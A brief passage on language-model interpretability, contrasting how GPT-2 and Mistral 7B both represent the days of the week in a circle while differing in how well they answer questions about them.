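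Models can represent something alike but differ in how well they answer questions about it. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both represent the days of the week in a circle, but GPT-2, unlike Mistral 7B, gets most questions about the days wrong.
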